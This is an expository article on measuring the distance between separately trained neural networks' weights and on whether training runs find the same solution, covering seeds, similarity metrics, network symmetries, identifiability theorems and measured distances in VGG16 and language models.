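# Distance in parameter space between separately trained neural networks, and whether training runs find the same solution

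## What is compared when two trained networks are compared

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets their values. Listed in a fixed order, the weights form a vector, so a network with ten million weights corresponds to a single point in a ten-million-dimensional space, called its parameter space. Two networks of the same design are two points in the same space, and anyone who has both sets of weights can calculate the distance between them, although it is much harder to know what to conclude from that distance.

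Two networks trained with the same design, data and settings, but different random choices, usually perform about equally well. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points in test accuracy across 4,000 such training runs. The weights of two such networks, however, look almost unrelated. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) trained VGG16, an image classifier with sixteen layers of weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They compared two of the resulting networks layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sixteen values ranged from −0.009 to 0.072.

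In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) trained a small network from three random starting points on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The three networks began far apart in parameter space and moved further apart during training, yet each fit its training images perfectly and classified about 50% of new images correctly. Whether they are three solutions or one solution expressed by three sets of parameters depends on what "the same solution" means, and there are several reasonable meanings.

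### Runs, seeds and the random choices between them

A run is one complete training of a network, from starting weights to final weights. The software first fills the weight vector with small random numbers. It then takes a batch of training examples, computes the loss (a number that grows as the outputs get worse), works out in which direction each weight should move to lower the loss, and takes a small step that way. It repeats this thousands of times. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write the whole process as

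$$\theta_T = \mathcal{T}^{\,T}(\theta_0;\ \xi_1,\dots,\xi_T)$$

where θ₀ is the vector of starting weights, θ_T the vector after T steps, 𝒯 the operation of taking one step, and each ξ the randomness that enters at that step. Two runs of the same recipe can differ only through θ₀ or through the ξ's. The difference θ_T − θ₀, a run's final weights minus its starting weights, is its displacement.

A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure whose output looks random but repeats exactly when the seed is the same. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) notes that the generator typically determines the starting weights and may also decide which examples go into each batch. "Different seeds" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that two runs have independent starts, with starting weights that were drawn separately, or that they have a shared start,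 with identical weights that diverge later.

Two networks that share an initialization are easily mistaken for two that were initialized separately. Tian and colleagues examined the public training script for a well-known method of joining two trained networks by a curve of low loss. The script sets the seed to 1 by default, so a user who runs the published command twice gets two networks that started from the same weights. For such a pair of VGG16 networks, the per-layer cosines were between 0.45 and 0.98.

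Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, distinguish five sources of randomness:

- the starting weights;
- the order in which the training examples arrive;
- data augmentation, meaning random changes to each example, such as cropping an image or flipping it left to right;
- random operations inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training;
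- low-level arithmetic, since the libraries that run on graphics processors gain speed by letting the exact result of an operation vary slightly.

Unlike the other sources of variation, the arithmetic is not controlled by a seed. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation, and found that users could switch the variation off but lost about 15% in speed. Even differences this small can affect training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs on a graphics processor that agreed in every other respect had different weights within 100 steps, whereas runs on an ordinary processor could be made to give identical predictions. Summers and Dinneen also altered a single starting weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows. After three passes through the data, the altered network had 41% accuracy and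 the original 31%, though both finished at about 90%.

To study one source of randomness, an experimenter varies it and holds the others fixed. This requires a separate seed for each source, but many published comparisons use a single seed for all of them.

### Four senses of "the same solution"

The strictest sense of "the same solution" is *same weights*, where every number in one network's weight vector equals the corresponding number in the other's. Two runs meet this standard only if they make the same random choices and round their calculations in the same way.

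The next sense is *same up to symmetry*. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function exactly the same. The standard example is reordering the hidden neurons (those between input and output) together with their connections. Two networks are the same in this sense if some symmetry turns one weight vector into the other. In practice, aligning two networks means applying a symmetry to one so that its weights or activations match the other's as closely as possible.

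Whether two networks are in the *same basin* depends on the loss. Every point in parameter space has a loss, which we can picture as height in a landscape where trained networks sit in low places. Roughly, two networks share a basin if the loss does not rise along the straight line from one to the other. The formula is below.

The loosest sense, *same behaviour*, requires only that the two networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever their weights. Networks can agree to different degrees, and how closely they agree depends on which inputs are used. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues point out in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that large networks can represent functions that agree on the training data and differ vastly elsewhere.

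These senses run from strict to loose in what they require of the weights, but two networks can meet a stricter sense without meeting every looser one. Reordering a network's neurons produces a copy that is the same up to symmetry and behaves identically, yet the straight line between the copy and the original can pass through a region of high loss. Whether two networks share a basin can therefore depend on whether they are compared as trained or after alignment. Two networks in the same basin can also give different answers to particular inputs.

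Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than any of the four. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs might make exactly the same mistakes, or they might make mistakes on entirely different inputs and so disagree on 20% of all inputs.

### Measures on the weights

Parameter distance is the Euclidean, or L2, distance between two weight vectors a and b:

$$\lVert a-b\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

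Some papers use the square of this quantity, which is convenient because the squared distances of the separate layers add up to the squared distance of the whole network. Both versions count every weight equally, regardless of how much it affects the output. They also don't adjust for the size of the network, even though a distance of 10 is large between vectors of length 5 and small between vectors of length 1,000.

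Relative distance deals with size by dividing by the length (the norm) of one of the vectors:

$$\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

This leaves out the absolute scale, and the result depends on which network goes in the denominator. That choice should matter little for runs that differ only in their seeds, since Tian and colleagues found that the spread of each layer's weights stays nearly constant from seed to seed.

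Cosine similarity compares directions alone:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It does not depend on the length of either vector.

For example, two networks with three weights each might have weight vectors a = (2, 1, 2) and b = (1, 2, −2). The differences are 1, −1 and 4, and their squares sum to 18, so the parameter distance is √18, or about 4.24. Both vectors have length 3, so the relative distance is about 1.41. The products of matching entries are 2, 2 and −4, which sum to zero, so the cosine is 0. If the second network instead has weights c = (4, 2, 4), which is twice a, the cosine of a and c is 1 because they point in the same direction. The distance between them is 3, and the relative distance is 1 if divided by the length of a, or 0.5 if divided by the length of c.

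For vectors of equal length, the two scale-free measures carry the same information, because the relative distance equals √(2 − 2cos). It is 0 for identical vectors, √2 (about 1.414) for vectors at right angles, and 2 for opposite ones. A relative distance near 1.4 between networks of similar norm therefore means that their weights have almost no direction in common. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) gives an example with adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify an existing network. The weight changes from two seeds had a cosine of 0.026 and a relative distance of 1.396, as the formula predicts. The adapters nevertheless computed nearly the same function. Any two adapters built this way are almost perpendicular, whatever they compute.

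Researchers can apply all these measures to one layer at a time to see where two networks differ. A single figure for the whole vector can obscure this because the largest layers dominate it. In the shared-start pair of VGG16 networks, the lowest cosine was in a middle layer and the highest was near the end of the image-processing layers. Per-layer values do not show how layers work together. For example, a change in one layer may cancel a change in the next.

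### The loss barrier

To find out whether two networks share a basin, an experimenter mixes their weights in varying proportions, runs each mixture as a network in its own right, and records the loss L. The loss barrier is the largest rise above the line that joins the losses at the two ends:

$$B(a,b)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1}\Big[L\big(\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b\big)-\big(\lambda L(a)+(1-\lambda)L(b)\big)\Big]$$

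If the two networks have losses of 0.1 and 0.3, their average loss is 0.2. If the rise is greatest at the halfway mixture, which has a loss of 1.2, the barrier is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. Two networks with a barrier near zero are linearly connected, and by convention they lie in the same basin.

Entezari and colleagues proposed this version of the formula, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) also uses it. An earlier version, from Frankle and colleagues in 2020, subtracts the plain average of the two end losses, and *BUMP* (2026) uses that one. The two versions agree when the end losses are equal. When they are not, the older formula can give a nonzero barrier even if the loss slopes steadily from one end to the other. With end losses of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, it gives 0.1 for such a slope, while the newer formula gives 0. *BUMP* also describes an accuracy barrier, which compares the lowest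 accuracy along the line with the average accuracy of the ends.

A barrier describes the loss only along the straight line between two networks. Two networks with a high barrier may still be joined by a curved path of low loss, and Tian and colleagues construct such paths. Kwok and colleagues explain that a barrier above zero shows that two networks do not share a convex basin (one in which the loss stays low along every straight line between two points), but that concluding from a zero barrier that they share a basin requires an additional assumption.

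### Measures on activations and outputs

A network's representation of an input is the vector of activations that it computes for that input at some layer. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, scores the similarity of two sets of representations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. One passes the same n inputs through both networks and collects the activations in two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, one computes

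$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the subscript F denotes the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the linear form of CKA, the most common one. The same number comes out if one tabulates, for each network, how similar it makes every pair of inputs, and then compares the two tables. A score of 1 means that the tables match up to scale, and 0 that the two sets of activations have no linear relation.

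CKA does not depend on the order of the neurons, on any rotation of the activations, or on their overall scale. Some older measures are also unaffected by any invertible linear change, but Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure gives all representations the same score when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and the inputs' activations are linearly independent. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the usual estimate of CKA can be too high when there are few inputs, and describes a corrected version. Some papers convert the score to an angle, where 0 means a perfect match and π/2 means no match. Kwok and colleagues caution that a high score does not guarantee a shared basin, since networks can have matching representations but differently arranged weights.

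Behaviour itself is simpler to measure. Benjamin and colleagues define the distance between two functions f and g from their outputs on N inputs:

$$\lVert f-g\rVert \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert f(x_i)-g(x_i)\rvert^2}$$

In their experiments, a few hundred inputs were enough to estimate it to within a few per cent. Summers and Dinneen use the disagreement rate, which is the share of inputs that two classifiers label differently. This is a cruder measure because it leaves out how confident each classifier was. They found that pairs of networks with about 90% accuracy disagreed on 10.7% of inputs, roughly midway between the extremes of 0 and 20% worked out above. Neither measure covers inputs outside the sample.

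### Adversarial examples and the transfer rate

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network get it wrong. Such inputs matter even though they fall outside any ordinary sample. For an image x, the attacker looks for a small change δ that alters no pixel by more than a set limit and makes the network mislabel x + δ. The attack may count as successful if the network gives any wrong label, or only if it gives one that the attacker chose in advance. The second is harder, so figures for the two are not comparable.

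The direct way to find δ is to calculate how the loss responds to each pixel, and that calculation requires the weights. An attacker who can reach a network only through a web service does not have them. What the attacker can do is train or download a substitute, build the attack on that, and try the result on the target. The transfer rate measures how often this works:

$$\text{transfer rate}=\frac{\text{attacks that succeed on both networks}}{\text{attacks that succeed on the substitute}}$$

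If 800 altered images fool the substitute and 200 of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is 25%. The target might have misclassified some of those 200 anyway, so the rate means little without the target's error rate on the unaltered versions.

A substitute is useful to the attacker only to the extent that it shares the target's weaknesses. If it has the same weights as the target, or the same weights up to symmetry, it computes the same function, so every attack transfers. Being in the same basin as the target does not guarantee that attacks transfer. Neither does matching the target's behaviour on ordinary test images, because the attacker is searching for inputs unlike them.

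## Why networks that compute the same function can lie far apart

### The distance between random vectors

Training starts from random numbers, so two networks are already some distance apart before either has learned anything. Suppose that each starting vector holds n weights, all independent draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The squared length of such a vector is a sum of n squares that average σ², which makes the length very close to σ√n. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of n products, each as likely to be negative as positive. Most of the sum cancels, and what remains has a typical size of σ²√n. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, σ²n, gives the typical size of the cosine:

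$$\lvert\cos(a,b)\rvert \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

With a million weights, the cosine of the angle between two runs' random starting vectors is typically about 0.001, so the vectors are almost exactly at right angles. Two random arrows on a sheet of paper may well point in similar directions, but in a million dimensions this practically never happens. The vectors also have almost the same length, so the distance between them is about √2, or 1.41, times that length. Real training software uses a different standard deviation for each layer's starting weights, but the argument holds for each layer, and for the whole network because squared distances add up. It does not apply to parameters that every run starts at the same value, such as biases that begin at zero.

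### What training adds to the distance

Let s be a run's starting weights and d its displacement, so that its final weights are s + d. For two runs A and B, the squared distance between the final weights is

$$\lVert s_A-s_B\rVert^2+\lVert d_A-d_B\rVert^2+2\,(s_A-s_B)\cdot(d_A-d_B)$$

The first term depends only on the random starting weights, and the second compares the two runs' displacements. The third is zero if the displacements are at right angles to both sets of starting weights, which is a reasonable first guess in so many dimensions.

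Take a network with a million weights and a starting standard deviation of 0.02. Each starting vector has length 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and two of them lie 28.3 apart. Let each run move by 10, at right angles to the starting weights. Each final vector then has length √(400 + 100), or 22.4. The results depend on how far the two displacements agree:

| Cosine of the two displacements | Final distance | Relative distance | Cosine of the final weights |
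|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 28.3 | 1.26 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 30.0 | 1.34 | 0.1 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 31.6 | 1.41 | 0 |
| −1 (opposite) | 34.6 | 1.55 | −0.2 |

Two runs that made exactly the same change to every weight end up 28.3 apart, and two runs whose changes have nothing in common end up 31.6 apart, only 12% further. The raw distance barely depends on whether the runs learned the same thing, because most of it comes from the starting weights. The cosine of the final weights is more informative here, since its value of 0.2 is two hundred times the chance level of 0.001. Saving the starting weights, subtracting them from the final weights, and comparing the displacements is better still. When two runs start from the same weights, the first and third terms vanish and the distance is the length of d_A − d_B.

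The right-angle assumption can fail when training uses weight decay, as many recipes do. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which gives the displacement a part that points back towards zero. If it leaves only half of each starting weight, the starting weights contribute 14.1 to the distance instead of 28.3. Long training can also produce displacements much larger than the starting weights. With displacements of 100 in the example, the runs would still end up 28.3 apart if their displacements were identical, but 144 apart if they were unrelated.

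Two training runs can learn the same features in different neurons. The distance between their weights depends on which weights changed, so it can be large even when the runs have learned the same thing.

### Reordering hidden neurons

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an incoming weight, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output adds up the results, each times an outgoing weight:

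$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Listing the incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight of each neuron in turn gives the vector (1, 0, 2, 1, −1, −3), which has Euclidean length 4. Swapping the two neurons gives (1, −1, −3, 1, 0, 2). The output is the same for every x because the order of terms doesn't affect a sum, but the two vectors are 7.2 apart. The network halfway between them has two identical neurons and computes −ReLU(x − 0.5). For x = 1 it outputs −0.5, whereas both originals output 2, and such differences can create a loss barrier between a network and its reordered copy.

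The neurons in a hidden layer of size h can be ordered in h! ways, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons and a number with 1,167 digits for 512. For a network with several hidden layers, the total is the product of the counts for each layer.

If the weights of different neurons are roughly independent with mean zero, a randomly shuffled copy of a network lies about as far from the original as an unrelated network does. A random shuffle leaves, on average, one neuron in its old place, however many there are, and every other neuron's weights are then compared with those of an unrelated neuron. In a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, the expected cosine between the original and shuffled weights is therefore about 1/h, and the relative distance is about √(2 − 2/h). With 512 neurons that distance is 1.413, compared with 1.414 for two unrelated vectors. In the example with a million weights,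 shuffling the neurons of run A would put the copy roughly 31.6 away without changing what the network computes. The estimate is too high for networks whose weights share a common mean or whose neurons resemble each other, because a shuffle then exchanges similar numbers.

Nothing makes separate training runs arrange a layer's neurons in the same order. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual random starts treat all neurons in a layer alike, so every ordering of a given start is equally likely, and that under gradient-based training, shuffling the starting neurons simply shuffles the final ones. Two runs can therefore learn essentially the same features in a layer but assign them to different neurons, depending on their starting weights. Their displacements will then look unrelated, so the table's figure of 31.6 is expected whether or not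 the runs learned the same features.

Entezari and colleagues modeled independent training by randomly reordering the units of one trained network several times and treating the copies as stand-ins for networks trained from different seeds. They compared the loss barriers between these copies with those between real runs, using more than 3,000 trained networks, and concluded that the copies were a good approximation. Researchers have since developed algorithms that search for the ordering of units that best matches one network to another.

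Networks that use tanh instead of ReLU have another symmetry. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), changing the sign of a neuron's bias and of every weight into and out of it does not change the network's output. Each of the h neurons in a hidden layer has two equivalent versions, and the neurons can be in any order, so the layer has 2^h × h! equivalent arrangements.

### Rescaling

Reordering produces a finite number of copies, all with the same length. A ReLU neuron also has a continuous family of equivalent versions. Multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so one can multiply the incoming weights and bias by α, divide the outgoing weights by α, and leave the function unchanged:

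$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)=\frac{a}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha wx+\alpha b)$$

The first neuron in the example has incoming weight 1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 2. With α = 10 these become 10, 0 and 0.2, a distance of 9.2 from the original. With α = 1,000 the distance is 999. The distance has no upper limit, and every neuron can have its own α. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term "ReLU scale orbit" for the set of all weight vectors reachable this way.

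Rescaling probably accounts for much less of the distance between real runs than reordering does. Entezari and colleagues point to empirical evidence that training favours a balanced scaling, whereas it favours no particular ordering. One reason is weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. For this neuron the sum is α² + 4/α², which is smallest when α² = 2. Both weights are then about 1.41 and the sum is 4, compared with 5 before rescaling. Changing α can therefore change the training objective even though the function stays the same. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, similarly notes that when only the outgoing weights are penalised, one cannot rescale the first layer to a standard size and assume that nothing else has changed.

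Normalisation layers also allow weights to be rescaled without changing the network's function, and no other layer has to compensate. A normalisation layer subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. If the activations are 1, 2 and 3, it produces roughly −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling all the weights and biases that feed it turns the activations into 2, 4 and 6, but the output stays the same. The match is very slightly inexact in practice because software usually adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. This scaling doesn't affect cosine similarity within a single layer. It can change the cosine similarity for the whole network, because scaling layers by different amounts changes how much each contributes to the total.

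### Rotations inside transformers

Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain places where one matrix multiplication follows another with no ReLU or similar function in between. Bürgin and colleagues note that the symmetry group is much larger for linear layers, because one can insert any invertible matrix after the first multiplication and undo it in the second.

An attention head is the part of a transformer that decides how much one position in a text should draw on another. It multiplies the activations at the first position by a matrix W_Q to get a query vector, multiplies those at the second by a matrix W_K to get a key vector, and takes the dot product of the two. Rotating both vectors by the same angle leaves the dot product alone. For instance, the query (1, 0) and the key (1, 1) have dot product 1. A quarter turn makes them (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the dot product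 is still 1. In matrix form, for any rotation R,

$$(RW_Q)^{\top}(RW_K)=W_Q^{\top}R^{\top}R\,W_K=W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

The entries of W_Q and W_K can all change while the attention head computes exactly the same thing. The same is true of the two matrices that determine what information the head passes on. Some transformers mark a word's position by rotating its query and key. In those models, only rotations compatible with the position code leave the head's computation unchanged.

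Rotations can also act on the main vector to which each block of the model adds its results. One rotates every matrix that writes to the vector and applies the reverse rotation to every matrix that reads from it. The model then computes exactly the same function, provided that the normalisation only divides by the vector's length and its adjustable scale factors have been multiplied into the next matrix. If the normalisation also subtracts the mean, the rotation must leave one particular direction fixed.

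Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from different seeds, which set both the starting weights and the data order. They note that reordering the attention heads, along with the weights that read from them, moves the weight vector far away without changing any prediction. Between pairs of seeds, CKA was between 0.88 and 0.99 in every layer, while the median cosine between the raw activations was between −0.0004 and 0.0042. They conclude that the runs compute nearly the same function in an essentially rotated coordinate system, which inflates the raw distance between seeds. However, these measurements can't distinguish a general rotation from a plain reordering of the neurons, because CKA ignores both.

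### When a function determines its weights

Because of these symmetries, a network's function does not completely determine its weights. Identifiability theorems concern whether two networks that compute the same function must be related by a known symmetry.

Sussmann answered it in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states the result for

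$$f(x)=d+\sum_{i=1}^{h}a_i\tanh(b_i x+c_i)$$

The condition is that the network must have no redundant neuron. In terms of the weights, this means that:

- no outgoing weight a_i is zero, since that neuron would have no effect;
- no incoming weight b_i is zero, since that neuron would only add a constant;
- no two neurons have the same pair (b, c), and no two have pairs that differ only in sign, since one neuron could do the work of both.

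If two such networks compute the same function, reordering neurons and flipping signs can turn one into the other. The equivalent weight vectors are then 2^h × h! isolated points. A randomly drawn weight vector meets the condition with probability 1. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, extends the result to tanh networks with many layers, under conditions that rule out certain exact coincidences among the weights.

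A comparable result for ReLU networks came later, in Phuong and Lampert's *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2020). They considered networks with a single output, at least two neurons in each hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. For every such architecture, they constructed one network whose neurons can be reordered and rescaled to produce any other "general" network of the same architecture that computes the same function on a bounded open region of inputs. Almost all networks are general; the’exceptions are degenerate cases, such as networks with neurons that exactly cancel.

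The proof uses the places where the function bends. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces, and a crease between two pieces marks where some hidden neuron switches on or off. First-layer neurons make straight creases. Creases from later layers can change direction where they cross those from earlier layers, so these changes can reveal which layer a crease belongs to. The position of a neuron's crease determines that neuron's incoming weights up to a scale factor. Once the first layer is recovered, the argument is repeated with that layer's outputs as the new inputs. This works only if there are enough crossings, and Phuong and Lampert built their network to have them. The theorem guarantees one suitable network for each design, but it doesn't guarantee that a typical trained network is suitable.

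They conjectured that it would not hold for more general designs. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that it extends much further. For any widths of at least two in the input and hidden layers, there is an open set of weight vectors that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. Because the set is open, randomly drawn weights have a real chance of landing in it. Grillo and Montúfar also show that the maximum number of independent directions in which a small change of weights can change the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron removes one direction because it can be rescaled without changing the function. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output has 661 parameters and 40 hidden neurons, which leaves 621 directions.

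An open set can still be a small part of the whole space. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that ReLU networks with further symmetries also make up a set of positive measure, so a random draw can produce one. For example, suppose a second-layer neuron's incoming weights and bias are all negative. Its inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, so it always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights can then take any values, and its incoming weights any negative values, without changing the function. Removing the neuron would remove this freedom, but Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of networks in which no neuron is removable and the function still leaves some weights undetermined.

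### How overparameterised networks escape the theorems

A network is overparameterised when it has more neurons than its function requires. If two tanh neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, and outgoing weights of 2 and 3, only the total of 5 matters. Outgoing weights of 0 and 5 would give the same function, and so would 1,000 and −995. These equivalent networks form an infinite line in parameter space. Farrugia-Roberts proves that if a network with one hidden tanh layer has any redundant neuron, paths made of straight segments connect all of its equivalent weight vectors, and the function stays the same along these paths. If the function needs no more than half of the available neurons, seven segments are always enough. The paths also connect copies of the network that have their neurons in a different order, although such copies are isolated from each other when no neuron is redundant.

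Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of producing an exactly redundant tanh neuron, but training does not choose weights at random. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may favour solutions with redundant neurons because they are simple. This is a conjecture, and the theorems do not cover it. Exact duplicates are unlikely in practice, but if two neurons were nearly identical, their outgoing weights could change by large, offsetting amounts with little effect on the function.

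*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these redundancies for networks with one hidden layer. They include neurons that duplicate each other, groups whose contributions cancel, and groups that rely on the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), which lets one flip the sign of a neuron's incoming weights if other neurons supply the missing linear term. For a small task with two binary inputs, Theiss and colleagues built overparameterised networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated representations, as measured by the similarity between the activations for each pair of inputs. One way to do this is to add an active neuron whose outgoing weights are zero. Measures of representational similarity such as CKA can therefore be low even for networks that compute the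 same function. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest norm makes the representation unique again, so weight decay might prevent the most extreme cases.

The theorems also require two networks to agree on every input in some region of the full input space, whereas real data occupy only part of that space. If the corner pixel is black (value 0) in every image of a dataset, the weights from that pixel never affect any output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) states the general rule that the first layer's weights can change freely in directions in which the data have no component, without affecting the outputs on those data. The weights in these directions also receive no training signal, so without weight decay they keep their random starting values and add to the distance between two runs however long training lasts.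 Bürgin and colleagues extend the idea to inner layers, whose inputs are often close to low-dimensional too, and to transformations that preserve the function only approximately on the data. Even when one deliberately makes neurons different by blocking some of their inputs, a neuron may be able to recover a missing pixel from correlated pixels.

Two trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function. Phuong and Lampert raise the possibility that the set of weights that compute a given function exactly is small, while the set that compute it to within a small error is disproportionately larger. A theorem about networks that compute exactly the same function does not rule out two networks whose outputs are nearly equal but whose weights are not related by any symmetry.

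### Nearby weights that behave differently

A small distance between two networks does not guarantee similar behaviour either. A network's output changes continuously with its weights, so two networks that are close enough give nearly the same output on any given input. How close they must be depends on the network and on the direction in which their weights differ.

A ReLU neuron with incoming weight 0.01, bias 0 and outgoing weight 100 outputs x for any positive input x. Adding 0.01 to the incoming weight doubles the output, while adding 0.01 to the outgoing weight raises it by 0.01%. Both changes move the network the same distance in parameter space, but the first has ten thousand times the effect of the second. Rescaling the neuron so that both weights are 1 would make the two effects equal without changing the function.

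Many small weight changes can also add up to a large change in a neuron's weighted sum. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 incoming weights with standard deviation 0.02, and its inputs are all 1 or −1. The weight vector has length 2, and the weighted sum is typically about 2 in size. If each weight changes by 0.001, the total change has length 0.1, or 5% of the weight vector's length. If the signs of the changes are random, the sum shifts by about 0.1. If each sign matches that of the corresponding input, the changes all add together and the sum shifts by 10, five times its usual size.

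The same holds for the loss. Near a minimum, a small step of length r along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,\lambda r^2$$

Starting from a minimum, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in a direction where the curvature is 100. A step of 100 raises it by the same amount in a direction where the curvature stays at 0.0001. Two networks 0.1 apart can therefore differ as much in loss as two networks 100 apart.

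## Measured distances between runs with different starting weights

Two runs with independent starting weights begin at a relative distance of about √2, or 1.41, and should finish at about the same relative distance if their displacements are unrelated. Measurements of trained networks are close to this value. Tian and colleagues found per-layer cosines between separately initialized VGG16 networks that correspond to relative distances between 1.36 and 1.42 for layers of equal norm.

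In 2018, Benjamin and colleagues compared the weights and outputs of three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image. The three networks' weights moved further apart during training, but the runs followed similar paths when plotted by the distances between their outputs.

Two vectors at right angles move apart whenever they get longer, so the growing distance between the weights is not very surprising. The similar paths in function space are more informative, but they come from only three runs of a small network.

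### A language model with a billion weights

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed measurements for language models. The paper is mainly about which prompts get past a model's safety training, but it also compares the weights of the underlying models. These models come from DataDecide, a public collection from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For each of 25 training datasets, DataDecide includes three runs of a model with about a billion weights. Each run processes 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 69,369 steps, and its seed sets both the starting weights and the data order.

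Two runs on the same dataset with different seeds ended at a cosine of 0.0004 and a relative distance of 1.42. For vectors of equal length, that cosine would give a distance of 1.414, and a difference of about 1% in length is enough to explain the rest. The cosine is tiny but still roughly ten times what one would expect from two random vectors with a billion entries. This could be because some parameters start at the same value in every run, such as the scale factors of the normalisation layers, which all start at 1 in these models.

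Chang and colleagues then retrained one of the models twice from its original seed. They checked that the reruns started from exactly the same weights as the original and used the same data order. The reruns differed from the original only in their hardware and software, and in small arithmetic variations that a seed doesn't control. The table compares the resulting distances, along with earlier ones from a smaller model with 150 million weights.

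| Runs compared | Same start and data order? | When | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, different seeds | No | End of training | 1.42 |
| 1B, original and either rerun | Yes | End of training | 1.34 |
| 1B, the two reruns | Yes | End of training | 1.32 |
| 150M, different seeds | No | Step 1,250 of 38,157 | 1.41 |
| 150M, original and rerun | Yes | Step 1,250 of 38,157 | 1.15 |
| 150M, two reruns | Yes | Step 1,250 of 38,157 | 1.12 |

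At the end of training, a rerun of the billion-weight model was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed. The first rerun had already reached 86% of the distance between different seeds after 2,500 steps, less than 4% of training. Chang and colleagues also compared runs that started from the same weights step by step. The relative distance was 0.0000025 after one step and about 0.02 after 100 steps, even when both runs used the same machine.

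The cosine distinguishes a rerun from a separate start much more clearly than the distance does. The first rerun had a final cosine of 0.110 with the original, compared with 0.0004 for different seeds. In a vector with a billion entries, a cosine of 0.110 is far too large to be chance, even though the rerun's relative distance of 1.34 is close to the √2 baseline.

Each of these two weight vectors can be treated as the sum of a shared part and a part of its own. If the separate parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part, a cosine of 0.110 means that the shared part has about a third of each vector's length. The shared part might be what weight decay left of the starting weights, or it might come from training that pushed both runs the same way, and the final cosine alone isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

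Despite this distance, the models performed about equally well overall. The first rerun had a loss of 2.649 on text kept out of training, while the three released runs averaged 2.655. The standard deviation between seeds, pooled over the 25 datasets, was 0.0125.

### Similar representations in different coordinates

Speck and Shepard found a similar separation between eight GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. Across the 28 pairs, the average distance between the final weights was 532.9. This figure can't be compared directly with √2 because it isn't divided by the length of either weight vector. If the vectors are at right angles and equally long, each has a length of about 377, which for 124 million weights means a typical weight magnitude of 0.034. The average distance hardly changed in the second half of training, going from 534.7 at step 5,049 to 532.9 at the end.

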